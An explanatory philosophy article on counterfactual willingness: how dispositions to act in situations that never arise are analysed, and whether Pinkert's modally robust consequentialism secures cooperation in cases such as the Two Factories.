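# Willingness to act in situations that never arise: what it is and what it can secure

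## What is it to be willing to act in a situation that never arises?

Counterfactual willingness is an agent's readiness to do something in a situation that never arises. A country may be ready to retaliate against an attack that nobody launches, and a neighbour may be ready to take in a family whose house never burns down. Moral philosophers study such readiness because it seems to bear on how good an agent is and on what a group can achieve together. It also matters in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In both fields, what an agent *would* do can affect the agent's outcome even if the situation never arises.

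### Act, intention, disposition, policy

Suppose Ruth has lent Omar $1,000. She would forgive the debt if he asked, but he never asks, and he pays her back.

Forgiving the debt would be an act on a particular day, and in this story Ruth never forgives it. She may still intend to forgive it if he asks, perhaps having decided this on the evening she lent the money. Philosophers speak of "pure intending" when an agent intends to do something but has not yet taken any step towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Since Donald Davidson's work in the 1970s, most philosophers of action have counted such an intention as a mental state in its own right, though followers of Elizabeth Anscombe disagree and hold that a person who intends to do something is already, however faintly,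 in the course of doing it.

A disposition is a fact about what an agent would do if a given situation arose, whether or not it does. It doesn't require an intention, so it can be true that Ruth would forgive Omar even if she has never thought about it. An agent can also have the intention without the disposition, as when Ruth sincerely intends to forgive Omar but finds, once he is standing in front of her, that she wants the money.

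A policy covers more than either. It is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every information state the agent might be in, where an information state is everything the agent knows and observes when choosing. Ruth's policy might be to forgive if Omar asks and trade has been bad, demand half if he asks and trade has been good, toss a coin if he asks and she can't tell, and otherwise do nothing. Her willingness to forgive after a bad year is one part of this policy. She can follow the policy without ever having formulated it, and formulating it doesn't guarantee that she will follow it.

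Philosophers have mostly analyzed dispositions using things simpler than people, such as a glass that is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, an object has a disposition to behave in some way under some condition just in case it would behave that way if the condition held. This analysis faces two kinds of counterexample. One is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so that it would conduct if touched even though it is dead. The other is a fragile glass in careful packing, which would survive a blow. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass still has the disposition to break when struck. They hold that it instead has the disposition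 to break when struck *without the packing*.

Cases like the device and the packing also arise with people. Ruth might be hard-hearted but have a sister who would shame her into mercy as soon as Omar asked, or she might be kind but have a sister who would turn him away at the door. The simple analysis is good enough for Omar, who only needs to know what would happen if he asked, but it works less well for judging whether Ruth deserves any credit.

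### How to tell what would have happened

Omar never asks, so nobody can find out by watching Ruth whether she would have forgiven him. The claim that she would have is a counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if something false were true. Philosophers usually evaluate such statements by a method that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed separately.

*A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) starts from how a person decides whether to believe an "if" statement. The person adds the "if" part to their beliefs, makes whatever changes keep those beliefs consistent, and sees whether the "then" part follows. Stalnaker turned this into an account of truth using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A conditional is true if its "then" part is true in the world in which the "if" part is true and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual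 world". To apply this to Ruth, we keep her character, her savings and her fondness for Omar as they are, change just enough for him to ask, and consider what happens next.

Lewis's version ranks worlds by how close they are to ours and permits ties. In the usual simplified statement, a counterfactual is true when its "then" part holds in *all* the closest worlds where its "if" part holds. If Ruth would decide by tossing a fair coin, she forgives in some of the closest such worlds and refuses in others, so for Lewis it is false that she would forgive and false that she would refuse. On Stalnaker's account, one of the two must be true, even if we could never find out which.

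Only the closest worlds count, so adding detail to the "if" part can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if struck, but not if it had soaked in water overnight and were then struck. Willingness works the same way. Ruth would forgive Omar if he asked, but it does not follow that she would forgive him if he had just bought a yacht and then asked. Anyone who relies on another person's willingness relies on it across some range of circumstances, and that range needs to be stated.

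"Closest" cannot just mean "most alike overall". Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would plausibly have been a nuclear war, even though a world where the button fails and peace continues is far more like ours. Lewis answered with a ranking of what makes a world close, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out. Avoiding large breaches of natural law matters most, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then avoiding small breaches. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. A world where the button fails needs an extra small breach and gains only rough resemblance, so it is further from ours than a world where war follows.

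Even this ranking has awkward cases. Suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin comes up heads. It sounds right to say that you would have won if you had bet, which means holding fixed how the coin fell, and Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such examples. A rival approach uses causal models, which are diagrams of which variables determine which. To test a counterfactual, you set a variable by hand, cut its links to its own causes, and recalculate only the variables it affects. None of this changes the verdict on Ruth, but it matters once somebody has predicted a choice, because people then disagree about whether to hold the prediction fixed while imagining a different choice.

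Such facts may also not exist. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are strictly false, since physics leaves a minute chance of nearly anything. Writers in ethics, however, commonly write as if there is always a fact about how an agent would act. The standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) depends on such a fact. A student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes them, the student gets a first-rate job; if the professor declines, the student finds weaker comments elsewhere and gets a second-rate job. But if the professor agreed, the comments would never arrive, and the student would get no job. Actualists conclude that Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists think that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing and then writing the comments is possible and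 best. The actualists' advice rests on what Procrastinate would do after agreeing, a situation that never arises if the professor follows the advice. Hájek's doubt probably matters little in such cases, since a 99.9 per cent chance that the comments would never arrive supports the same advice.

### How an unused disposition can matter

Granted that Ruth would have forgiven Omar, it may still seem an idle fact, since she never had to.

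A willingness to act can have effects even if the occasion for acting never arises, provided that somebody responds to it. Suppose Omar keeps his shop stocked through a bad winter, when he could have sold everything to raise the cash, because he knows Ruth well and is sure that she would let him off paying her if spring brought no customers. Spring is good and he pays. Ruth's willingness to let him off has kept the shop open, though she never had to act on it. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, describes a case with higher stakes, in which what one person can bring about depends on what another would do in a situation that may never arise. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite sides of a river, and both pollute it. Ben can get a clean river by changing his own methods, provided that Ann would run a clean plant if he did, but he can't if she would go on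 polluting regardless.

A disposition can also matter because a predictor has already acted on it. A predictor is an agent or device that forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast. Suppose Omar's landlord, before granting the lease, worked out that Ruth would never ruin a tenant over a debt. By the time Omar could ask Ruth for anything, the lease is signed, and she could not undo it by being harsh. The best-known case of this sort is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent does get to choose here, but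 by then the predictor has already responded to the agent's disposition by putting the million in the box or leaving it out.

Suppose nobody knows or guesses what an agent is willing to do. Two lenders are both repaid on time. Had the borrowers failed to pay, one lender would have forgiven the debt and the other would have sent in the bailiffs immediately. The lenders have done the same things with the same results, but many people would still think better of the first. Pinkert defends a judgement of this kind. If Ben is going to pollute whatever happens, Ann's willingness to join him in producing cleanly makes the world no better, yet Pinkert holds that if she lacks it, there is something wrong with her as a moral agent. On his view, a good agent does the right thing reliably and for the right reasons. Act Consequentialism, the view that an agent ought to do whichever available act has the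 best consequences, cannot by itself explain the difference between having this willingness and lacking it, because the acts and their consequences are the same either way.

An argument for one of these claims does not support the others. If Ruth's leniency is worth having because Omar relies on it, that is no reason to value it where nobody could detect it. Her leniency could also make her a better person without having done anyone any good.

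### Two meanings of "the same situation"

Suppose Omar does write to ask, but the letter is lost in the post. Ruth's evening goes exactly as it would have if he had never written. The difference between the two situations may matter a great deal to Omar, but Ruth has the same information in both, so any policy gives her the same instruction. Pinkert runs into this limit with a version of the factory case in which Ann and Ben choose at the same moment. Ann correctly infers from Ben's past conduct that he will pollute. If he produced cleanly instead, she could not know it when she chose. So it cannot be true of her that she would do the best thing whatever Ben did.

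"The same situation" can also mean the same in every respect, including the whole past and the laws of nature. Suppose the letter arrives and Ruth reads it and forgives the debt. Could she have refused, with everything up to that moment exactly as it was? If the past and the laws together fix the future, it seems she could not. Incompatibilists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, accept this and conclude that we must reject either determinism or free will, while compatibilists look for a sense of "could have" that is consistent with determinism. The closest-world method does not settle the dispute, since the nearest world in which Ruth refuses need not match ours in every detail of its past or laws.

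So "she could have acted differently in the same situation" may be a claim about what Ruth can tell apart, or about freedom and physics. The lost letter is a problem for the first claim even if determinism is false.

### Expected value

When Ruth made the loan, she could not be sure of getting it back. The usual way to compare options under uncertainty is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that Omar promised $100 in interest, and that Ruth thought it 95 per cent likely that he would pay everything and 5 per cent likely that he would pay nothing. The expected gain from lending was 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $45. Not lending would have gained her nothing, so if money was all she cared about, she did well to lend.

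The probabilities have to take account of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. But an act can make an outcome more likely in two senses, by helping to cause it or by being a sign of it, and decision theorists disagree about which sense should guide a choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, while evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the highest expected value.

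EDT and CDT agree about the student, since studying is both a cause and a sign of passing. They conflict in Newcomb's problem, where taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is inside but does not cause it to be there. EDT therefore favours taking one box, and CDT favours taking both.

Both rules rank the acts open to an agent at the moment of choice. Ruth never has to choose whether to forgive, which leaves three questions about dispositions like hers. Can an agent act differently in two situations that are identical, in either sense of the word? How should a theory of rational choice treat a disposition that is never tested, particularly one that would leave the agent worse off if acted on? Does being prepared to act well in situations that never arise secure a good outcome for agents in the situation they are actually in?

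## If everyone would do their part when others do theirs, does the best outcome follow?

Readiness to cooperate may secure a good outcome if everyone has it, if only some people do, or not at all. Pinkert's Two Factories case illustrates these possibilities with numbers.

Ann and Ben each employ 100 workers, and another 100 people live by fishing downstream. The waste from one factory is enough to kill every fish in the river, and waste from the second does no further damage. An owner who produces cleanly while the other pollutes cannot compete and has to close, but if both produce cleanly, both stay open. Pinkert stipulates that nothing matters morally here except livelihoods. He also stipulates that each owner can only pollute or produce cleanly, so they cannot meet to work out a common plan. The number of livelihoods that survive is then:

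| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann produces cleanly** | 300 | 100 |
| **Ann pollutes** | 100 | 200 |

The split outcomes are the worst because the fish die anyway and the clean factory closes, so only the polluter's 100 workers still earn a living.

Game theorists call a combination of acts a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own act. This case has two equilibria, one in which everyone produces cleanly and one in which everyone pollutes. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) points out that the case has the same structure as an example in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), in which two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

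### Why neither owner acts wrongly

Suppose both owners pollute, and 200 people keep their livelihoods. If Ann would have produced cleanly had Ben done so, then Ben acted wrongly according to Act Consequentialism, because 300 people would have kept their livelihoods in that case.

Pinkert therefore adds that both owners are uncooperative, meaning that each would pollute even if the other produced cleanly. If Ben had produced cleanly, 100 livelihoods would have been left instead of 200, so he acts rightly by polluting. The same is true of Ann, so each owner's unwillingness to cooperate makes the other's pollution right. Both know all this, so neither can claim to have misjudged the situation.

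The knowledge matters because consequentialists have a good reply when people are unsure whether they make a difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. A shopper with no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, which is reason enough not to buy. But suppose the shopper learns that the other customers will buy exactly 66 chickens. Buying one more brings the total to 67, which triggers the same two orders as 66. The purchase does no harm, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists have no objection to it. He regards such cases as rare. Pinkert replies that they are common in some markets, and he also thinks that a moral theory should imply that something is wrong with Ann and Ben.

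### What Pinkert requires of a moral theory

His requirement, which he calls On-the-hook, is that whenever a group of agents gratuitously fails to bring about the best outcome open to it, there must be "some relevant morally objectionable facts about some of the agents". A failure is gratuitous if the agents have no excuse for it, and the usual excuse is ignorance that is not their fault.

Pinkert defends On-the-hook by starting from the idea that if everyone always met all of morality's requirements, the world would be as good as people could make it. It follows that if the world falls short, somebody has failed to meet a requirement. He doesn't argue from the premise that rightness depends on the good that people can do together, because an Act Consequentialist denies it. Baum places On-the-hook in a family of similar claims that philosophers call the principle of moral harmony, after a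 1980 article by Fred Feldman.

On-the-hook does not say that anybody *acted* wrongly. If Ann's pollution were wrong, she ought to have produced cleanly, which would have put her 100 workers out of a job without saving any fish. Pinkert thinks demanding that would be reckless. He looks for the fault in what Ann and Ben would have done in situations that never arose.

His proposal, Modally Robust Act Consequentialism, requires an agent to act optimally in the actual world and to be such that she would act optimally in response to any combination of acts by the other agents. Forcehimes and Semrau, who reject the view in *The Difference We Make* (2015), call these the "action" and "character" conditions. As things are, Ann and Ben both satisfy the action condition but fail the character condition. If Ben produced cleanly, Ann would still pollute, leaving 100 livelihoods when she could have secured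 300, and Ben would do the same if Ann produced cleanly.

Ann meets the character condition only if she would match Ben, producing cleanly if he does and polluting if he pollutes. An owner who would produce cleanly even beside a polluter also fails the condition, since she would needlessly lose 100 jobs.

Two owners who match each other could both pollute or both produce cleanly, so matching alone cannot secure the better outcome. If Ann and Ben both pollute, each is making the best reply to the other's pollution. The action condition can rule out this worse outcome, because Act Consequentialism judges Ann's act by counting how Ben would react to it, instead of holding his act fixed. If Ben would produce cleanly once Ann did, then 100 livelihoods are lost because she pollutes, and her polluting is wrong.

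The character condition includes the action condition, because what the others actually do is one of the combinations of actions open to them. The two are still worth distinguishing. An agent can meet the action condition only because of what her neighbours happen to do, as the uncooperative Ann does, and matching by itself can leave two perfectly willing people with neither doing their part.

### The proof for two agents

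Pinkert claims that, by his principle, at least one agent is at fault in every case where agents gratuitously fall short. His argument starts with two agents who may have any number of options. An act is potentially cooperative if it belongs to at least one of the best combinations of acts open to the pair.

1. The pair has fallen short of the best outcome. So at least one of them, call her Ann, could have performed a potentially cooperative act that she did not perform. (There may be several best combinations. Two people who would be equally happy to meet at the station or the museum can fail by each going to a different one.)
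2. Either Ann's actual act was optimal or it wasn't. If it wasn't, she acted wrongly and fails the action condition.
3. If it was optimal, then performing the other act would not have led to anything better. But that act belongs to a best combination, so Ben must have been going to leave the combination incomplete.
4. Ben could have completed it. He would therefore have acted suboptimally if Ann had performed her part, and he fails the character condition.

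One of the two is at fault either way. The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the factory case, or even on the case being a coordination problem.

The proof assumes that if a pair could have done something together, each of them could have done their own part in it. An undated manuscript, *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem*, describes an election in which this is false. Vincent and Virgil are the only voters. Because of a natural defect, the voting machines accept two votes for the good candidate or two for the mediocre one, but never one of each. Both men vote for the mediocre candidate. Given Virgil's vote, Vincent could not have voted for the good candidate, and the same goes for Virgil, so neither acted wrongly. Each would also have voted for the good candidate if the other had, since the machines allow nothing else. Yet the pair could have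 elected the good candidate. The proof fails at its first step, because neither voter could have performed a potentially cooperative act.

According to the manuscript, two people can have an option together when neither has his share of it because voting takes two stages. Each man must first press his button halfway, and the buttons unlock only if both have half-pressed for the same candidate. At the first stage, however, each would have half-pressed for the mediocre candidate even if the other had not, which is ordinary uncooperativeness. The manuscript's reply is that a criticism of the first stage is not a criticism of the vote as a whole. That reply may be a problem for someone who wants every wrong group act to correspond to a wrong individual act. But On-the-hook requires only some objectionable fact about somebody, and the first stage supplies one. A version without stages would be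 a real counterexample, but then it is hard to see what would make it true that the voters could have brought about the better result.

### When one of them has to move first

"Ann would match Ben, and Ben would match Ann" is circular on any single occasion. If Ann decides first, Ben can see what she has done and match it, but she cannot match an act he has not yet performed. If they decide at the same time, neither can respond to the other. Pinkert accepts that his proof tacitly assumes that agents choose in sequence.

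The good outcome requires only one of them to match the other. If Ann goes first and knows that Ben would match her, she can have 300 livelihoods by producing cleanly or 200 by polluting, so the action condition requires her to produce cleanly. Ben sees this and can have 300 by joining her or 100 by polluting, so he joins her and never acts on his disposition to answer pollution with pollution.

The order in which the proof considers the agents does affect whom it shows to be at fault. Suppose again that Ann goes first, but that Ben would pollute whatever she did. Both pollute. If the proof starts with Ann, her act was optimal, and the fault lies in how Ben would have responded to a better one. If it starts with Ben, his act was optimal too, since Ann had already polluted and would still have done so if he had produced cleanly. By this argument Ann fails the character condition, though she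 may be perfectly willing and simply had to decide before him. The sensible repair is to apply the character condition only to acts an agent can observe before choosing. On-the-hook requires only that somebody be at fault, and the proof still establishes this if it starts with whoever moves first.

Pinkert does not require the order to be fixed in advance. If either owner might go first, both can be disposed to match whenever they go second, and in that sense each would respond to the other, though only one will use the disposition on a given occasion. He adds that an uncertain order may make it hard for agents to know what they need to know.

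In game theory, Dutta (2012), *Coordination need not be a problem*, reaches a similar result for games of common interest, in which all the players prefer one particular combination of acts to every other. Two Factories is such a game if both owners care only about the total number of livelihoods. Dutta proves that if players move at different times and the game has a finite horizon, the combination that everyone prefers is the only result of subgame perfect play. Play is subgame perfect when each player's plan is the best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This requirement plays the same role as Pinkert's character condition, because in both cases the good outcome depends on what players would do in situations that never arise.

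### From two agents to any number

Pinkert extends the proof by induction. He assumes that whenever a group of *n* agents gratuitously falls short, his principle is violated, and shows that the same must then hold for *n* + 1 agents. The two-agent proof supplies the first case, so the result follows for three agents, then four, and so on.

We can see how this works by adding a third owner, Cara, with another 100 workers. Any one factory's waste kills the fish, and a clean factory closes if either of the others pollutes. If all three produce cleanly, there are 400 livelihoods, and if all three pollute, there are 300. If only one is clean, 200 remain, and if only two are clean, 100 remain. Suppose all three pollute.

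If Ann's pollution was not optimal, she fails the action condition and the search is over. If it was optimal, then even if she had produced cleanly, Ben and Cara would not both have done so. Pinkert now treats Ann's clean production as a fixed feature of the situation, which leaves two agents, Ben and Cara, who would have fallen short of the best outcome open to them. The two-agent proof shows that one of them would have been at fault.

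So far, this fault exists only in a situation that never arose, and Pinkert has to show that it implies a fault in the actual world. Suppose the fault is Ben's. Perhaps he would have acted suboptimally if Ann had produced cleanly. Then he is already disposed to act badly in a possible situation, so he fails the character condition. Or perhaps he would have acted well in that situation but been disposed to act badly if Cara had also acted differently. Then there is a possible combination of acts by Ann *and* Cara to which he would respond badly, so he again fails the character condition. The same reasoning applies to *n* agents.

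The argument would fail if Ben and Cara had an excuse in the imagined situation, for instance because they couldn't tell that Ann had produced cleanly. Pinkert rules this out with an assumption he calls modally robust knowledge. The agents know all the relevant facts, they would still know them if others acted differently, and their knowledge would then be just as robust. The last part is needed because in larger groups the proof moves from one imagined situation to another nested within it, and the agents must stay well informed at every step. The assumption also means that nobody can deceive anybody else. Pinkert counts agents as knowing something if they have a true belief backed by enough evidence that the remaining doubt doesn't affect which act has the highest expected value.

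We can calculate how much doubt is too much in the case of the two factories. Suppose Ann goes first, is certain that Ben would answer pollution with pollution, and assigns probability *q* to his answering clean production with clean production. Her expected result from producing cleanly is 300*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 + 200*q* livelihoods, compared with 200 from polluting. She should produce cleanly only if *q* is above one half. If Ben is entirely willing but Ann, given her evidence, reasonably puts the chance at 40 per cent, producing cleanly has an expected result of 180. She pollutes, he does the same, and 100 people lose their livelihoods though both owners were willing to save them. On-the-hook does not apply here, because Ann has an excuse and the failure is not gratuitous.

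### Waiting for everyone else

The character condition is very demanding. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* objects that a cooperative agent would need to be ready to respond optimally to every way others might act, and that there are perhaps infinitely many. The manuscript proposes an easier condition, under which an agent counts as cooperative as long as she would do her part in the best joint outcome if all the others did theirs.

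The easier test, combined with the action condition, is enough for Ann and Ben but not for three owners. Suppose each of the three would produce cleanly if both of the others had already done so, but not otherwise. All three pass the easier test. Yet if Ann went first and produced cleanly, the second owner would have seen only one clean factory and would pollute, and the third would then pollute too. Ann would have closed her factory and reduced the total from 300 livelihoods to 200. So she rightly pollutes, the others rightly do the same, and they end up with 300 when they could have had 400.

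Everyone in this story would do their part if all the others did theirs, and everyone acts rightly, yet the best outcome doesn't follow. The fault shows up under Pinkert's stronger condition, which requires people to be ready to act optimally whatever the others do. If Ann had produced cleanly, the second owner ought to have done so too, because the third would then have followed and all 400 livelihoods would have survived. An owner who would have held back at that point fails the condition. Because it is stricter, people who meet it are also willing to go second or third, when the others have not all acted yet.

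### Willingness on one side only

In the two-owner case, Ann might be cooperative while Ben would pollute whatever she did. If Ben goes first, he pollutes, and Ann pollutes too because she wants to keep her workers employed. If Ann goes first, she pollutes because she knows he will. Either way, the result is 200 livelihoods, the same as when neither owner was willing. Ann's willingness only means that Ben could bring about a better outcome by not polluting.

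Her willingness can change the verdict on Ben's act. When he goes first and she would match him, he could have secured 300 livelihoods by producing cleanly. His pollution is therefore wrong under plain Act Consequentialism, even without the character condition, but that verdict does not make the fishers any better off.

Therefore, if two owners are both unwilling, one of them becoming willing won't improve matters unless it also leads the other to change. Pinkert's guarantee applies only when everyone in the group meets both conditions, so it gives Ann no assurance about what her own willingness will achieve among people who don't.

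### Making willingness known

Pinkert's main practical example is a market in weapons. A rich warlord arms child soldiers, and the number of weapons he buys depends on strategy and on how many children he can recruit, and hardly at all on price. If one dealer refuses to sell, another steps in. The price may rise a little, but the warlord buys as many weapons as before and they do as much harm. Because each dealer can know this, Pinkert denies that cases of full knowledge are rare.

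Suppose the dealers together offer far more weapons than the warlord wants. Pinkert concedes that his principle does not then imply that a dealer acts wrongly by offering hers. It does imply that she ought to be someone who would not offer any if too few others were offering weapons to meet the demand. But the other dealers may not know this about her, and if they don't, her willingness gives them no reason to withdraw.

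So Pinkert also requires her to make sure the other dealers know of her willingness. She could sign a contract that commits her not to sell once a certain number of other dealers have signed the same contract. More simply, she could stop offering weapons now. Pinkert regards this as a way of telling the other dealers that she is ready to join in cutting the warlord off, even though her withdrawal alone would not keep any guns from the warlord.

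He calls this application sketchy and stipulates the new requirement without arguing for it. He also admits that the requirement can conflict with making the world better, for example when the other dealers have no interest in cooperating and the dealer's withdrawal would put her employees out of work. But the action condition already requires her to announce her willingness if doing so would persuade enough other dealers and the good of that would outweigh the harm, and it forbids the announcement if it would persuade nobody and lead to job losses. A separate duty to make willingness known therefore adds something only if announcing it and keeping quiet would have equally good results, or if the duty rests on something other than results.

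## Is unwillingness to cooperate a moral fault?

Ann would go on polluting even if Ben stopped. Since Ben will not stop, she does the most good she can by polluting, and her unwillingness to cooperate makes nobody worse off. Several philosophers still find fault with people like her. They disagree about whether such people violate a duty or just have worse characters than they should.

### A breach of duty or a defect of character

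In *The Concept of Moral Obligation* (1996), Michael Zimmerman makes openness to cooperation part of a person's duty. He calls people intransigent if they would act in the same way however others acted, and he holds that "one ought transigently to do the best one can". On this view, Ann ought to pollute, given what Ben will do, while remaining ready to join him in producing cleanly. If she pollutes without that readiness, she has not done what she ought, even though the river ends up in the same state.

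Frank Jackson, in *Which Effects?* (1997), imagines two intransigent sharpshooters who kill the same victim when either would have done so alone. Jackson thinks consequentialists should accept that neither acted wrongly, but add that both have bad characters, because in a certain case they would have done wrong. Kierland, in *Cooperation, ‘Ought Morally’, and Principles of Moral Harmony* (2006), also counts unwillingness against the person instead of the act. Someone without a cooperative attitude will sometimes not be disposed to do as much good as possible, but Kierland does not think this is a reason to give up the simple theory that people ought to do the best they can.

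Pinkert agrees with Jackson and Kierland that the fault is a defect of character, but he states his principle in terms of what an agent *ought* to be. He thinks the same people are at fault under his principle and Zimmerman's, once both are properly specified.

Whether unwillingness to cooperate breaches a duty or is a flaw of character matters to anyone who thinks that Ann and Ben acted wrongly as a pair. One such critic is Robert Gruber of Springfield College, who discusses the faulty voting machines in his manuscript *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem*. He presented it at an American Philosophical Association conference in February 2018, but his 2024 CV does not list it as a publication. Gruber argues that if the pair acted wrongly, a solution must show that at least one of them also acted wrongly. Bad character is not a wrong act, so only Zimmerman's version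 counts as an attempt at a solution.

Pinkert doubts that the pair acted wrongly, because he doubts that unorganized groups can have obligations. He also argues against blaming people through their groups. Suppose Ann is willing to produce cleanly and Ben is not. They still pollute, so the pair still does wrong, if pairs can. If this wrong counts against each member, Ann is at fault for something she could not have prevented, however willing she was. If it counts only against the unwilling member, then Ben is blameworthy because of his unwillingness, which we could have condemned without mentioning the pair. This argument seems right, and it leaves Gruber's complaint persuasive only to people who already believe that unorganized groups can do wrong.

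### Why the effects of a disposition do not settle the matter

A consequentialist might judge dispositions, like acts, by their consequences, an approach called global consequentialism. This gives the wrong result for Pinkert's purposes, because Ann does no more good with Ben if she is willing to cooperate than if she is unwilling.

The global consequentialist can reply that a disposition should be judged over a lifetime. Perhaps cooperative people do more good in the long run, even if they do none on this river. Pinkert answers that dispositions can be very specific. If Ann were cooperative everywhere except in dealing with Ben over the river, she would do just as much good as if she made no exception. Pinkert adds that the long-run benefits depend on the neighbours. Among people who always frustrate attempts to improve things, a cooperative disposition may never do any good, yet Pinkert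 would still want people to have it.

Under Pinkert's assumptions, the best outcome is secured if everyone is cooperative, so it would help to ask which dispositions would be best if *everyone* had them. But we would then be judging Ann's character by what everybody together would bring about, while judging her acts by what she alone brings about. Pinkert sees no good reason to count consequences so differently for acts and character.

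Pinkert therefore appeals to virtue. He argues that, whatever morality requires, people who meet its requirements reliably and for the right reasons are in some way better than people who merely happen to meet them. A person with a psychopathic disorder might never break a moral rule, and we would still think something was missing. If Act Consequentialism is correct, the right reasons are facts about how much good an act would do. Ann's unwillingness shows that she does not care properly about the workers and the fishers. Pinkert treats good character as a separate standard that applies to her, not as a further valuable thing that she should produce more of.

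This account explains why Ann's unwillingness can be a fault even though it is harmless. It also makes the fault depend less on what Ann would have done. An owner who cares nothing for the fishers might still stop polluting if Ben did, because customers would boycott the last dirty factory on the river. She would respond optimally to either of Ben's acts, so she satisfies Pinkert's principle, but not out of virtue. Another owner might care a great deal and still fail to satisfy it, because her business partner would overrule her. Pinkert says only that reliable right action *typically* comes with the right reasons. If virtue is the ground, Ann's fault is her indifference, and what she would do is evidence of it.

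### Goods that depend on what someone would have done

Pinkert adapted his idea of robustness from lectures that Philip Pettit gave in 2011, but Pettit uses it differently. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), he claims that some of the goods people give one another consist partly in what the giver would have done in other circumstances. For example, someone who helps a new colleague move into an apartment may be an opportunist currying favour, or a friend who would have come even in a bad mood and at an inconvenient hour. Both helpers get the boxes upstairs, but only the friend also gives the colleague someone to rely on.

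Pettit counts this reliability as a consequence of the act, which brings it about together with the disposition behind it. He compares it to the way an air conditioner keeps a room within a range of temperatures and would have done so in different weather. On his account, friendship, honesty and respect all have this structure. To respect you, I must let you make your own decisions, and I must be disposed to do so across a wide range of circumstances.

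One might object that the colleague benefits only from *believing* that the helper is a friend. Pettit replies that people can learn long afterwards that someone was acting out of friendship, and then think they had a friend all along. This is plausible for friendship, but the sense of security that makes reliability so useful seems to require knowing at the time that someone is reliable.

If what people would have done belongs among the consequences of their acts, a consequentialist could perhaps criticize Ann without a separate standard of virtue. But the goods Pettit describes come from robustly providing an ordinary benefit, and Ann gives the fishers no benefit. Pettit himself says that these goods are irrelevant to collective action problems. His answer to those problems is that each contribution makes it more likely that enough people will contribute, but this does not apply to Ann,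 who knows that Ben would pollute anyway.

Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, rejects an earlier version of the theory, from Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), arguing that it implies "very implausible value judgements". This is certainly a risk once reliability counts as a benefit in its own right, because we then have to decide how much ordinary help it is worth. It may be reasonable to prefer a friend who carries ten boxes to a stranger who carries twelve on a whim. It is harder to believe that a friend's reliability could make up for giving a weaker dose of medicine than a stranger would, if the patient will never need either of them again. Pettit could give reliability little weight in such a case, but he would need to explain why. Pinkert avoids the problem because he never adds Ann's readiness to the value of the outcome.

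### When the best act makes a person worse

Forcehimes and Semrau have two objections to Pinkert. The first is that his principle can ask for the impossible:

1. The requirements of a moral theory must be ones that a person can meet together.
2. Pinkert's principle makes two requirements, one on how a person acts and one on her character.
3. People form their characters by acting, so the requirement about character is also a requirement on what they do.
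4. Sometimes a person can do the best act only by damaging her character.
5. In such cases nobody could meet both requirements, so the principle is unacceptable.

Their case for the fourth premise is called Dirty Hands. On a botanical expedition, you come across a man who is about to kill 20 children. If you kill one, he will let the other 19 go. Killing the child is the best act, but you can bring yourself to do it only by deadening your sense of the child's humanity, and afterwards you would act badly in many situations where you would once have acted well. If you refuse, all 20 children die, but you keep your character.

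Forcehimes and Semrau think such conflicts are also common in ordinary life. If Ann spends an hour improving production at her factory, she can't spend that hour preparing herself for adversity that she will probably never face.

Some of this conflict is only apparent. If killing the child would lead you to do harm later, Act Consequentialism already counts that harm as a consequence of the killing. Pinkert's principle also concerns how you would respond to other people's acts in the situation you are in. You could kill the child and still be someone who would have led all 20 children home if the man had put down his gun. If the killing has changed you by next week, that matters to the principle only in next week's situations. There is a conflict at the moment of choice only if the deadening goes so far that you would already have acted wrongly if the man had behaved differently. That could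 happen, and then the objection succeeds against the principle as Pinkert states it.

Pinkert has the beginnings of a reply, which he developed for another purpose. Consciously trying to maximize the good can backfire, for instance by spoiling friendships. Dale Jamieson has argued that people who adjust their emissions to everyone else's tend to become cynical, and that they should cut their own emissions whatever others do. In response, Pinkert suggests that the requirement to care about the good when deciding how to act may be only *pro tanto*, meaning that it has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it. A fully virtuous agent must still care about the good at some level, perhaps when she considers what sort of character to develop.

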